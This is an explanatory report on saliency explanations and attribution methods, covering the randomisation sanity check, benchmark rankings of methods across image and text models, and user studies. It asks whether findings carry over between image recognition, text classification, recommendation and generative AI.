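# Whether findings about saliency explanations carry over between image recognition, text classification, recommendation and generative AI

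## What saliency explanations are, and what it means for a finding to carry over

A saliency explanation is a display that marks which parts of one input a machine-learning model's output depended on, and how strongly. When a model labels a photograph "dog", the display is usually a coloured overlay, called a saliency map, that is strongest over the parts of the picture that counted most towards the label. For a written review, the display may be the text with some words shaded. The algorithm that computes the scores that determine the colours or shading is called an attribution method.

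Much of what researchers know about these displays comes from studies of image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Developers now add similar displays to text classifiers, recommender systems and generative models such as chatbots. Whether the findings from image classifiers hold for these other systems is an open question, and the answer depends partly on what "hold" means.

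### Scoring by deletion

The simplest attribution method removes one part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. If f(x) is the model's score for input x, the attribution of a part is f(x) minus f(x without that part).

Suppose a sentiment model gives the review "Slow start, wonderful ending" a 0.80 probability of being positive. Suppose also that an image classifier gives a photograph of a dog and a ball a 0.90 probability of showing a pomeranian. Delete each word of the review in turn, cover each quarter of the photograph in turn with a grey square, and the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

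| Input and full score | Part removed | New score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review, 0.80 | "slow" | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Review, 0.80 | "start" | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Review, 0.80 | "wonderful" | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Review, 0.80 | "ending" | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| Photograph, 0.90 | dog's face | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Photograph, 0.90 | dog's body | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Photograph, 0.90 | ball | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| Photograph, 0.90 | wall | 0.89 | 0.01 |

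"Wonderful" and the dog's face get the strongest colour. "Slow" gets a negative score, because the model rates the review more highly without it.

Both halves of the example have real counterparts. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square across a picture of a pomeranian. The probability of the right label dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the model's answer changed to "tennis ball" if the ball stayed visible. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from sentences and measured the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. One sentence, correctly labelled negative, called a film flat but praised a "revelatory" performance. "Revelatory" scored −0.90, which means the model gave the correct label a higher probability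 without the word. The scores also depended heavily on the model. Averaged over the test sentences that contained it, "wonderful" scored about 9.5 in the most accurate of the three networks tested and 0.7 in the least accurate.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that methods that delete parts of the input differ in how they remove a part, which behaviour of the model they explain and how they summarise each part's influence. Removing a part also does different things to the two inputs above. Without "wonderful", the review is shorter but still reads like a review, whereas very few photographs look like one with a grey square over a face.

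### How the common methods get their scores

Covering an image bit by bit takes many runs of the model, and most well-known methods work differently. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient of the class score, which measures how fast the score changes with a small change in each pixel and takes one backward pass through the network to compute. Integrated Gradients, a later variant, adds up such gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses the grids of activity in the last convolutional layer, a late stage of an image network that still preserves position. It sums these grids, weighting each by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hides random subsets of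 words or image patches, records the model's score for each altered copy and fits a simple linear model to the results, with more weight on copies close to the original.

These methods discard different information. Simonyan and colleagues plotted only the size of each gradient, so a pixel that counts against the label looks the same as one that counts for it. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. LIME keeps the sign, and Ribeiro and colleagues showed it in text by colouring words for the two competing classes differently, but on images they highlighted only the patches that supported the label. A reader of the coloured text could therefore see that "slow" counted against the label, while a typical saliency map would not show this for a pixel. If people then did better with the text display, the reason might be that it showed evidence against the label, rather than that it used text.

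### What the display marks in each domain

From here on, "domain" means a kind of AI application, defined by the combination of its data type, the form of its output, the user's task and what counts as a correct answer.

| Domain | Parts the display marks | Output it explains | Typical task for the user | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Pixels or regions | One label | Say what the picture shows, or check the label | Usually |
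| Text classification | Words | One label | Judge the text, or check the label | Often, though readers may disagree |
| Recommendation | Past purchases, or attributes of the item | A ranked list or predicted rating | Choose something to buy, watch or read | Depends on the person's taste |
| Generative AI | Tokens of the prompt (words or pieces of words) | A text or image with many parts | Use, edit or reject the result | Sometimes; many answers may do |

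Generative AI departs furthest from the original setting. A classifier produces one score, so one map explains it, but a language model produces its response token by token, and each token depends on the prompt in its own way. The tool in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) applies gradient saliency, Integrated Gradients and occlusion to generated text, and produces a grid that relates input tokens to output tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives each prompt token a single score, based on how much the token matters to the probability of the whole response. Its method is still a form of deletion, but it keeps the masked token's position in the prompt and lets it stand for any token in the vocabulary. Because each score covers the whole response, a user who wants to know why one sentence of a long answer is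 wrong needs the grid, or something like it.

### Faithfulness, performance and feeling

Some findings are about an explanation's faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model computed, whether or not it helps anyone. Researchers can measure faithfulness without participants, for example by blacking out pixels in order of their saliency and recording how quickly the model's score falls. They can also use the randomisation check, which replaces a model's learned weights with random ones to see whether the explanations change.

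Other findings concern performance, meaning what people can do with the display, such as spot the model's errors or make a better diagnosis. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) treats trust calibration, or knowing when to trust a model, as a separate outcome. But it is a kind of performance when researchers infer it from which of the model's answers people accept or reject.

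Researchers also measure people's trust, satisfaction and sense of having understood, usually by questionnaire. For example, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports positive effects on perceived understanding and perceived trust when a language model adds a short written account to an explanation display. Such findings are useful, but a person can feel well informed about a model and still predict its behavior badly.

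Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, measured all of these on the same maps. They recruited just under 170 graduates in information or communication technology and showed each one maps from a single method: Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that lets only positive gradients through. In each of twelve rounds, participants studied three pictures of one class with their maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about that class, and predicted which of six more pictures it would label correctly. Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of seven mathematical metrics. The Grad-CAM group's estimates were the most accurate, off by an average of 18 percentage points, compared with roughly 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

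The gaps in accuracy are small, and Kares and colleagues note that other benchmarks, with other metrics, rank Grad-CAM first. Even so, whether the best method for images also works best for text depends on what the method is meant to be best at.

### Tasks and comparison groups

How well people perform with saliency maps depends on the task. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps on images, which had mixed results, and sorted them by where the task directed people's attention. In an AI-focused task, people judge the model, for example by predicting its output or finding its biases. In a decision-focused task (Müller calls it "image-focused" because she covers only images), people use the model's help to decide about the case itself, such as a bird's species, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether to buy a book.

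The same display can help someone audit a model but fail to help someone understand the input. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. The highlighted words included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. An auditor learns from this that the classifier relies on irrelevant words, but someone trying to work out what a post is about learns nothing.

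Any claim that explanations help also needs a comparison, usually with a no-explanation baseline, a group that sees the AI's output without an explanation. Kares and colleagues had no such group, so their experiment can rank three methods against one another but can't show whether any of them is better than showing no map. A group that works without any AI can't serve as this baseline, because its members lack the AI's output as well as the explanation.

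Some experiments add a placebo explanation, such as randomly placed highlights, that looks like a real explanation but carries no information about the model. If trust rises as much with the placebo as with the real explanation, the information in the real explanation did not cause the rise.

Agreement with the AI is a misleading measure of whether an explanation helps. If an explanation makes people accept more of a model's answers, that is a gain when the answers are right, but it is overreliance (accepting wrong AI output) when they are wrong. Researchers can tell these effects apart only if the experiment includes wrong outputs.

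### What changes when the domain changes

Moving from bird photographs to film recommendations changes the data type, but also the output, the task, whether there is a correct answer, the stakes and often the users. *Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) divides the question of whether an experiment's result holds elsewhere into four dimensions: populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts. A change of domain can alter all four at once.

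Overreliance is harder to measure in recommendation because there is no correct answer. A researcher can count how often people accept a wrong bird species, but with a film recommender she first has to decide what counts as a wrong recommendation. It might be a film the viewer regretted watching, but she can't know that until the viewer has watched it, and the regret may depend on the viewer's mood. Ribeiro and colleagues mention earlier evidence that explanations can increase acceptance of film recommendations. The same result in a bird-identification task would be ambiguous at best, because people might be accepting more wrong answers.

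Stakes and users vary too. Müller describes image classification as fairly objective and says many image tasks lack the moral or legal weight of university admissions or predicting who will reoffend. Chest X-rays are an exception. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) proposes that differences in users and tasks explain some of the contradictions between studies. Most experiments recruit non-experts, and crowd workers often want to finish quickly for the money, unlike clinicians reading a scan.

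So if an image study finds a benefit and a text study finds none, the data type is only one possible cause, and it may not be the most likely one. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) followed the debate over attention weights, the numbers that determine how much a language model uses each part of its input. Critics found them poor explanations, but other researchers replied that the critics had tested only one type of language task and that the weights did better on others. This disagreement arose entirely within text. Chaszczewicz examined image, text and graph data and concluded that no method was reliable across all tasks.

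### Four things "it carries over" can mean

In this report, transfer means that a finding from one domain holds in another. Whether a finding transfers is a version of a question about experiments that *External Validity* (2015) quotes from Campbell and Stanley's 1963 work: to which populations, settings, treatments and measurements does an effect generalise? *Transferable XAI* (2026) uses the word for something users do, and studies whether they can apply an explanation of one prediction task to a related one. It describes participants who overgeneralised, including one who did mental arithmetic with the first system's factors.

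The weakest claim is that an effect has the same direction in both domains, so that explanations help in both or harm in both. A stronger claim is that the effect has the same size. Egami and Hartman also make this distinction, and note that generalising the size of an effect takes stronger assumptions than generalising its sign.

In an invented pair of experiments, people judge whether a model's output is correct. With pictures, the group without explanations gets 60% right and the group with saliency maps gets 72%. With reviews, the figures are 80% and 82%. Explanations help both times, so the direction of the effect carries over, but its size does not, falling from 12 percentage points to 2. A company that paid for highlighted reviews because of the picture study would be right to expect an improvement, but would probably regret the expense.

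The size of an effect also depends on how it is measured. If the review groups had scored 90% and 93%, explanations would have raised accuracy by three points, compared with twelve in the other domain, but would have removed 30% of the errors in both. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) examines which measure of effect generalises most easily in clinical trials. It counts an effect as generalising only if researchers can estimate it in the new population from the original trial and background facts about that population, without running a new trial. Meeting that standard for saliency explanations would require knowing the effect modifiers, which are the features of the task, cases or users that change the size of the effect.

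A ranking carries over if the method that performs best in one domain also performs best in the other. Two methods can help in both domains and still rank differently in each, so finding the same direction of effect doesn't establish the same ranking. Sometimes the ranking can't be tested because a method doesn't run in both domains. LIME works on words as readily as on image patches, but Grad-CAM needs a convolutional layer, which many language models lack.

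The most demanding claim is that explanations help or harm through the same mechanism in each domain. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for experimenters, recommends using theory to identify which factors matter when extrapolating a result, and a proposed mechanism is a theory of this sort. Müller suggests that saliency maps are useful when people need help locating the evidence. Her support for this is thin, consisting of a study of chess players in which one type of map helped and two others did harm. But the idea lets us predict things that we couldn't predict from an effect size alone. For example, highlighting should do almost nothing for a four-word review, where nobody needs help finding "wonderful", but it should be more useful for a forty-page contract, where finding the relevant clause may be most of the reader's task.

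## Computational tests on image and text models

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that some popular attribution methods produce nearly the same map for a photograph whether the image classifier has been trained or has random weights. Three years later, another group ran the same test on a text classifier and concluded that the finding did not transfer directly. But the image and text tests differed in several ways besides the data type.

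### How the randomisation check works

The check starts with a trained network and its saliency map for a picture. The experimenter replaces the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers and computes the map again. She then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on until nothing the network learned is left, and compares every new map with the original. Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised single layers while keeping the rest intact, to see which layers a map depended on. Their main network was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and they used smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

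A saliency map that reflects the model should change when the model's weights change. For example, the gradient of the linear model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so new weights produce a new explanation.

In a companion test, they shuffled the training labels. A large enough network can memorise random labels, and theirs reached over 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set but did no better than chance on new pictures. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same saliency maps as a properly trained network, those maps could not be explaining how a scan relates to a diagnosis.

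How similar two maps appear depends heavily on the measure used to compare them. Spearman rank correlation measures how closely the maps agree in ranking pixels by importance. Adebayo and colleagues computed it on signed scores and again on absolute values, which treat evidence for and against the label alike. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and HOG, which compares the directions of edges.

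Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, failed because their maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized. Measured by SSIM alone, though, Grad-CAM's maps changed about as little as those of the two methods that failed.

The failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, an image-processing filter that involves no model. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to convolution. In a network with a single convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby units are active. This pattern of activity is the same in all uniform regions but different at edges, so the map shows outlines even when the weights are random.

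Integrated Gradients was harder to classify. The outline of a bird stayed recognisable in its maps after several blocks of layers were randomised, and the maps also stayed similar to the originals on measures that ignore sign. But the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

People had already argued about this method. An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and three co-authors, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), claimed that random networks produce explanations similar to those of trained ones. Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018). Under each map they printed the sum of its scores, which approximates the difference between the model's output for the picture and for a black image. They also showed that the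 method passes if the test uses signed scores, as Binder, Weber and colleagues noted in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). In *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo and colleagues answered that a display usually can't show what the scores add up to, so the sum doesn't help the person looking at the map.

### What the input multiplier does

Integrated Gradients gives feature i of an input the score

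IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the input, F is the model's score for the class, and x′ is a baseline that stands for the absence of information, such as a black picture. The integral averages the gradient along the path from x′ (α = 0) to x (α = 1). The feature scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is the input multiplier, and it does not depend on the model. With a black baseline, it is the pixel's brightness. A black pixel therefore scores zero whatever the network has learned, and a bright pixel tends to get a large positive or negative score.

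In an invented example, four pixels differ from the baseline by 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and each averaged gradient is 1, so the scores are also 0.9, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Random weights might scramble the signs of the gradients to (1, −1, −1, 1), which would change the scores to 0.9, −0.1, −0.8 and 0.1. A map that shows only the size of each score would look the same in both cases, with the same two bright pixels.

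In practice, randomizing a model's weights also changes the sizes of its gradients. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by multiplying a fixed input by random vectors. They found that the input's structure still dominated the product, especially in sparse images such as white digits on a black background.

Integrated Gradients needs an extra step for text. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and the method scores every number. Nobody can read those scores, so the software adds them up to get one score per token. Suppose a token's embedding has four numbers, which differ from the baseline by (0.5, −0.4, 0.3, −0.4). With gradients (1, −1, 1, −1), the four products are all positive and add up to 1.6. With gradients (1, 1, −1, −1), the products are 0.5, −0.4, −0.3 and 0.4, which add up to 0.2. The positive and negative products mostly cancel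 in the second case, so a word that was dark on the display becomes almost white.

The scores cancel because the software adds them with their signs. If it added absolute values instead, the token would score 1.6 both times, and the text display would be as insensitive as the picture. Even with signed scores, the map still reflects some of the input, since a token whose embedding lies far from the baseline tends to get a larger total, positive or negative. The map therefore looks random only if the tokens also lie at roughly similar distances from the baseline. Pixels lie at different distances from it because they range from black to white.

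### Repeating the check on a sentiment model

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, ran cascading randomisation on image and text models. For images, they used an Inception network and compared maps by SSIM. For text, they fine-tuned BERT, a transformer language model, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They compared the text maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. They computed two versions of Integrated Gradients, which they call global (with the multiplier) and local (without it).

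On the image, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, while the maps with it still showed the picture. SSIM was almost twice as high with the multiplier as without it. On the text, the median cosine similarity was close to zero for both versions. Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to randomised weights on text than on images, and that conclusions from images do not directly transfer. They gave the two reasons explained above, that embeddings have less visible structure than pictures and that the scores cancel when summed.

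The comparison on images with and without the multiplier is convincing because the network, the picture and the measure all stay the same. It shows that the multiplier accounts for much of what survives randomisation in this method. The multiplier can't explain why Guided Backpropagation fails, since that method doesn't have one. Because the text experiments focus on Integrated Gradients, they don't show whether Guided Backpropagation, the clearest failure on images, would also fail on text.

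The comparison between images and text is weaker. The main figures use one input for each data type, with ten random draws of the weights per layer, though a follow-up on ten inputs gave similar patterns. The image tests used a convolutional network on photographs, while the text tests used a transformer on short sentences. The similarity measures also differed, and that alone may explain the result.

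Cosine similarity takes account of sign. For the four invented pixels, the cosine between the original and the scrambled scores is 0.12, but the cosine between their absolute values is 1, because those values are identical. The measured similarity therefore depends on whether the signs are kept.

In their appendix, Kokhlikyan and colleagues applied one measure to both images and text, the Spearman rank correlation between the original and the randomised maps. On images, the correlation dropped close to zero once the last layer was random, with or without the multiplier, as Adebayo and colleagues had found for signed scores. The text result was the same by this measure, with a median also close to zero, although the spread was wider.

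Image and text explanations therefore differ in what remains when sign is ignored. An image's saliency map keeps its outline when the evidence for and against the label has been scrambled, and a viewer who sees only the strength of the colour won't notice the scrambling. The text display in this study showed positive words in green and negative ones in red, so a reader could see a word switch between positive and negative. A two-coloured saliency map would also reveal more of the change in images, though Adebayo and colleagues found that the shape of the input remained visible even then.

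Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured infidelity, the squared error when the scores are used to predict how the output changes after a small disturbance of the input. On the Inception network, infidelity for Integrated Gradients with the multiplier rose from about 2.8 to more than 12 million at one stage of randomisation. On BERT it stayed tiny throughout. These figures can't be compared directly because they depend on the scale of each model's output. The researchers suspected that random weights had made the Inception network's output less smooth, and infidelity fell when they replaced its sharp-cornered activation functions with smooth ones. Altering the network can therefore change the measured quality of an explanation even when the data stay the same.

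### Problems with measuring similarity

Binder and colleagues found a flaw in SSIM when it serves as the score for this check. Part of the SSIM formula for two patches A and B is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If the patches are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the whole term is close to zero. A method that produces pure noise would therefore get an excellent result, since its maps before and after randomisation have nothing in common. Gradients in deep networks are notoriously noisy, which helps to explain why plain gradients do so well.

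Binder and colleagues also objected to randomising from the top down, because the lower layers keep their learned weights for most of the procedure. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake in the background, the layers above can't make the lake affect the output, and a faithful map should leave it blank both before and after randomisation. When the researchers randomised one layer of a ResNet, a network with connections that skip over layers, the model's outputs remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful explanation should hardly change either.

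They then compared the check with a deletion test on three convolutional networks and 1,000 ImageNet pictures. They replaced the highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred copies and measured the fall in the model's score. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, as did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed. So a method that had failed the randomisation check was better at finding the regions the model's answer depended on.

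Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only to test whether random weights change the map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such explanations, treats the check as necessary but insufficient, because a method can pass it and still give a user no useful information.

Researchers still use the randomisation check but have become more careful about how they measure similarity. *Playing the network backward* (2026) applies cascading randomisation to 565 ImageNet pictures using rank correlation and HOG, and omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) shows how far the measures can disagree. It reports that when the last three layers of the image network VGG16 were randomised, maps from SplitLRP, a variant of LRP, scored about 1.00 on rank correlation and 0.99 on HOG, which would mean that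 the maps had barely changed, but around 0.5 on SSIM.

Cosine similarity, the measure Kokhlikyan and colleagues chose for text, can mislead in the opposite direction. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer (a network that processes a picture as a sequence of patches), the model's built-in explanation still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation. But the rank correlation between patches had turned negative, and the overlap between the most important tenth of the patches before and after was 0.109, about what chance would give. When all scores are positive and vary smoothly, any two maps have a high cosine similarity. Using the same measure for images and text is therefore only a partial remedy, because the scores also have to be of a similar kind.

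*GeoXplain* (2026) reports the randomisation check for Aurora, a weather forecasting model. Every method tested collapsed once the randomisation reached the layers that read the input, and Integrated Gradients produced a nearly constant field. In the photographs, by contrast, the bird persisted, although a weather field is also a grid of numbers. The experiment measured how much spatial variation was left in the maps, over three forecasts and five random draws, so it adds a case in which the method responds to the model but does not explain why the results for photographs differ.

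### Whether the task explains the failures

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised an objection that applies even to images alone. In a picture of a handwritten digit, a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but a random network may respond to it too, because the rest of the picture is empty. The similarity between the two maps would then be due to the task and would not be evidence about the method. Ordinary ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since they often show one centred object.

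They put the argument in terms of causal graphs. The task determines both what the trained model learns and which pictures the researcher uses for the test. To isolate the model's effect on the saliency map, the researcher has to account for the task by trying tasks where a trained and a random network should attend to different things.

Yona and Greenfeld built such tasks. In the simplest, they erased the bottom half of half the digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from damaged ones. Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for this network and a random one. In another task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture of a digit, then trained one network to name the digit and another to tell what, if anything, they had added. They also pasted together pairs of small photographs, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet to name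 the object from one group of classes and ignore the other. The trained network's map covered the espresso, while the random network's map covered both pictures. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation did equally well on these tasks, so the check gave no reason to prefer either.

The objection weakens the claim that Guided Backpropagation is generally insensitive to the model. But for ordinary photographs, the method's maps still look alike for trained and random networks, so they can't help anyone tell the two apart. Yona and Greenfeld also rely mainly on example maps judged by eye, which the original paper had warned against. Binder and colleagues accepted that a method can fail for reasons other than insensitivity to the model, and Chaszczewicz similarly reads a failure as evidence about a particular combination of method, network and task.

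This matters for the comparison with text because a review sentence is more like the pasted pairs than like a lone digit. In "it is such a fantastic movie", a sentence Kokhlikyan and colleagues used, one word out of six determines the sentiment. A random network would pick out "fantastic" only by chance. Text might therefore pass the check more easily even if embeddings never cancelled, because its inputs contain many separate things to highlight. A test with both cluttered pictures and sentences would distinguish these explanations, but neither 2021 paper includes one.

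### Whether the best method stays the best

The randomisation check can show that a method's explanations don't depend on the model, but a developer choosing between methods needs a ranking. *M4*, a 2023 benchmark by Li, Du and colleagues, scored the same methods on nine image classifiers and five text classifiers, using 5,000 ImageNet pictures and a set of film reviews.

Most of their metrics avoid the need for a known correct explanation. One, called MoRF (most relevant first), hides the features in order of importance and averages the drop in the model's score:

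MoRF = 1/(L+1) × Σₖ [f(x) − f(x with the top k features hidden)], for k from 0 to L

A related metric, ABPC, also hides features in the reverse order and measures the area between the two curves. Other metrics test whether the scores predict the effect of random disturbances, or whether a map is similar to the average map from several models. Another test, for images, uses painted patches that the model is trained to depend on.

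The metrics often rank methods differently. On a ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored higher than Grad-CAM on MoRF (0.709 to 0.628) but lower on ABPC (0.377 to 0.424). Random scores got 0.599 on MoRF, close to Grad-CAM's result, but only 0.008 on ABPC. Hiding random pixels heavily damages a photograph, and MoRF alone doesn't distinguish that damage from the effect of hiding the important pixels. Across all pairs of models and methods, the correlation between MoRF and ABPC was only 0.29.

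Li and colleagues standardised the metrics within each model and combined them. The table gives the combined scores for two sizes of vision transformer and two sizes of BERT. Only the order within a column is meaningful. BT/H and BT/T are two versions of Bidirectional Explanations, and GA is Generic Attribution. Both methods are designed for transformers. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input.

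| Method | ViT-Base (images) | ViT-Large (images) | BERT-Base (text) | BERT-Large (text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT/H | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.2 | −0.94 |
| BT/T | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.46 |
| GA | −1.8 | −4.8 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | −1.9 | 0.87 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.79 | 0.28 | −5.6 | −4.1 |

Integrated Gradients ranks last on ViT-Base and first on BERT-Base. Rankings also change within a data type, with GA fourth on BERT-Base and first on BERT-Large. The rank correlation is 0.6 between the two image models and 0.4 between the two text models. Across the four pairings of an image model with a text model, it ranges from −0.6 to 0.6. Correlations over five methods are very rough, but these suggest that the order is less stable across data types than within them, and not very stable even within them.

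SmoothGrad's results differ most clearly between text and images. It came last on all five text classifiers but beat Integrated Gradients on three of the four vision transformers. Li and colleagues suspect that the noise it adds to embeddings is hard to tune. On tabular data, *OpenXAI* (2022) found SmoothGrad among the most faithful methods on a metric that disturbs the features an explanation ranks highest. LIME did well in *OpenXAI* and on text in *M4*, but the combined image scores exclude it because it first has to divide a picture into patches. Li and colleagues also caution that LIME's method overlaps with what MoRF and ABPC measure. The spread they report covers five metrics for image models and three for text models, so the combined scores may not be based on the same evidence for both.

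More recent work on images suggests that the network is a large part of the problem. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) kept the data, preprocessing and metrics fixed and tested 13 methods on eight networks, from a conventional convolutional network to several kinds of transformer. Rankings of the methods on convolutional networks did not reliably hold on transformers. Grad-CAM and a close relative scored highest at pointing to the right object on convolutional networks and most transformers, but did poorly on transformers that use linear attention, which needs less computation. A stricter test, which compared the maps with the exact outline of the object, showed that much of the two methods' apparent success came from a metric that was too easy to satisfy.

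Changing from a convolutional network to a transformer can reorder the methods even when every input is a photograph, so some of the apparent difference between images and text in the older comparison of Inception with BERT may come from the architectures. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* warns that conflicts between metrics also make rankings unreliable. It covers 17 methods, 20 metrics and 7,560 combinations of these with different networks and data types. Experiments with people are needed to test whether a better score helps anyone.

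There is less to compare for current language models because the attribution methods have changed. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) tests attribution on text classifiers built from models that include BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-2, and reports that its own method is the most faithful. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tests attribution on models that answer questions about pictures, and its own method, VTRACE, also comes first. Long generated answers raise further problems for attribution, but the ranking of established methods varies even on single answers. On one set of questions that the model had answered correctly, AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, beat attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights from layer to layer, by 0.560 to 0.541 on an insertion test that restores parts of the picture in order of importance. On another set, it lost by 0.389 to 0.403. Both papers include attention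 rollout, but neither's published comparisons include Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad, the methods behind most of the earlier findings, so these results can't extend the older ranking to newer models.

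## Experiments with people using image classifiers

Of the 68 user studies in Müller's review, 47 included a no-explanation baseline. Saliency maps improved people's performance in 55.3% of those 47 studies, made no difference in 70.2% and made it worse in 29.8%.

### What the percentages count

The three figures add up to about 155% because a study can belong to more than one group. Twenty-six studies reported a benefit, 33 a null effect and 14 a negative effect. If maps help people with one set of pictures, make no difference with a second and mislead them with a third, the study counts once in each group. A study in which maps raised accuracy but slowed people down would count under both benefit and negative effect.

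The percentages don't measure the size of the effects, so a gain of 25 percentage points counts the same as a gain of two. Müller set no minimum standard of quality, and only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. A null effect may therefore mean that the maps made no difference, or that too few people took part to detect a difference. Müller warns against overinterpreting the figures and did not calculate an average effect.

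The studies also cover a narrow part of image classification. At least 61.8% of them tested laypeople, mostly crowd workers, and 69.1% used everyday pictures that laypeople can easily classify. Only six tested experts in the field that the images came from. Most of the classifiers were convolutional networks. The ranking of attribution methods changes a lot between those and transformers, so people might do better or worse with maps from newer models.

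### Judging the model and judging the picture

Müller found that benefits were more common in AI-focused tasks than in decision-focused ones, and most consistent when people were looking for a model's biases. For example, in experiments Adebayo and colleagues published in 2020 and 2022, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, though they did not reject it outright. In the 2022 experiments, the maps helped when the model relied on a misleading feature of the pictures. They did not help when the researchers had trained the model on wrong labels or reset its weights, because people then tended to look only at the model's answers. So even if a map changes when the weights become random, people may not notice.

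Saliency maps rarely helped people classify pictures themselves, whether the task was easy or hard. Two studies reported gains on everyday pictures, but one compared people's accuracy with random guessing, and the other compared regions selected by an attribution method with random regions, so neither comparison can show that a map is better than no map. Maps also did little for doctors reading medical images or specialists classifying sonar images of mines. They did help in training, where people who learned to tell similar categories apart with maps as feedback were more accurate in a later test.

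The two kinds of task also differ in when maps help. In AI-focused tasks, the benefits came mostly when the model was wrong, and in decision-focused tasks only when it was right. Müller considers this plausible because people use the maps for different purposes. Someone checking a model needs to notice that it relied on the wrong part of the picture, while a doctor needs the map to point to the right part. If the map highlights healthy tissue, she may see a disease that isn't there. In a study included in Müller's review, Sayres and colleagues (2019) found that maps improved physicians' diagnoses when the disease was present but led them to diagnose it in normal images.

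Average effects are hard to compare across studies because they depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose saliency maps raise participants' accuracy by ten points when the model is wrong and don't change it when the model is right. The average gain is then five points in a study where half of the model's answers are wrong, but one point where only a tenth are. Researchers control this share, so anyone comparing an image experiment with a text experiment should check it first.

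Decision-focused and AI-focused tasks are also hard to tell apart. Müller counted a task as decision-focused if people judged whether a fragment of a picture matched a word, but as AI-focused if they accepted or rejected a model's label for a picture. She acknowledges that these tasks have the same structure.

### Where the evidence is, and what it is

Müller attributes much of this to the fact that a saliency map shows where in the picture the model found its evidence but not what it used there. If the map covers a dog's ear, the model may have used the ear's shape, its length or the colour of its fur. Knowing the location is enough to reveal that a model recognises wolves by the snow behind them, but not to explain how a model tells apart two breeds whose ears differ slightly.

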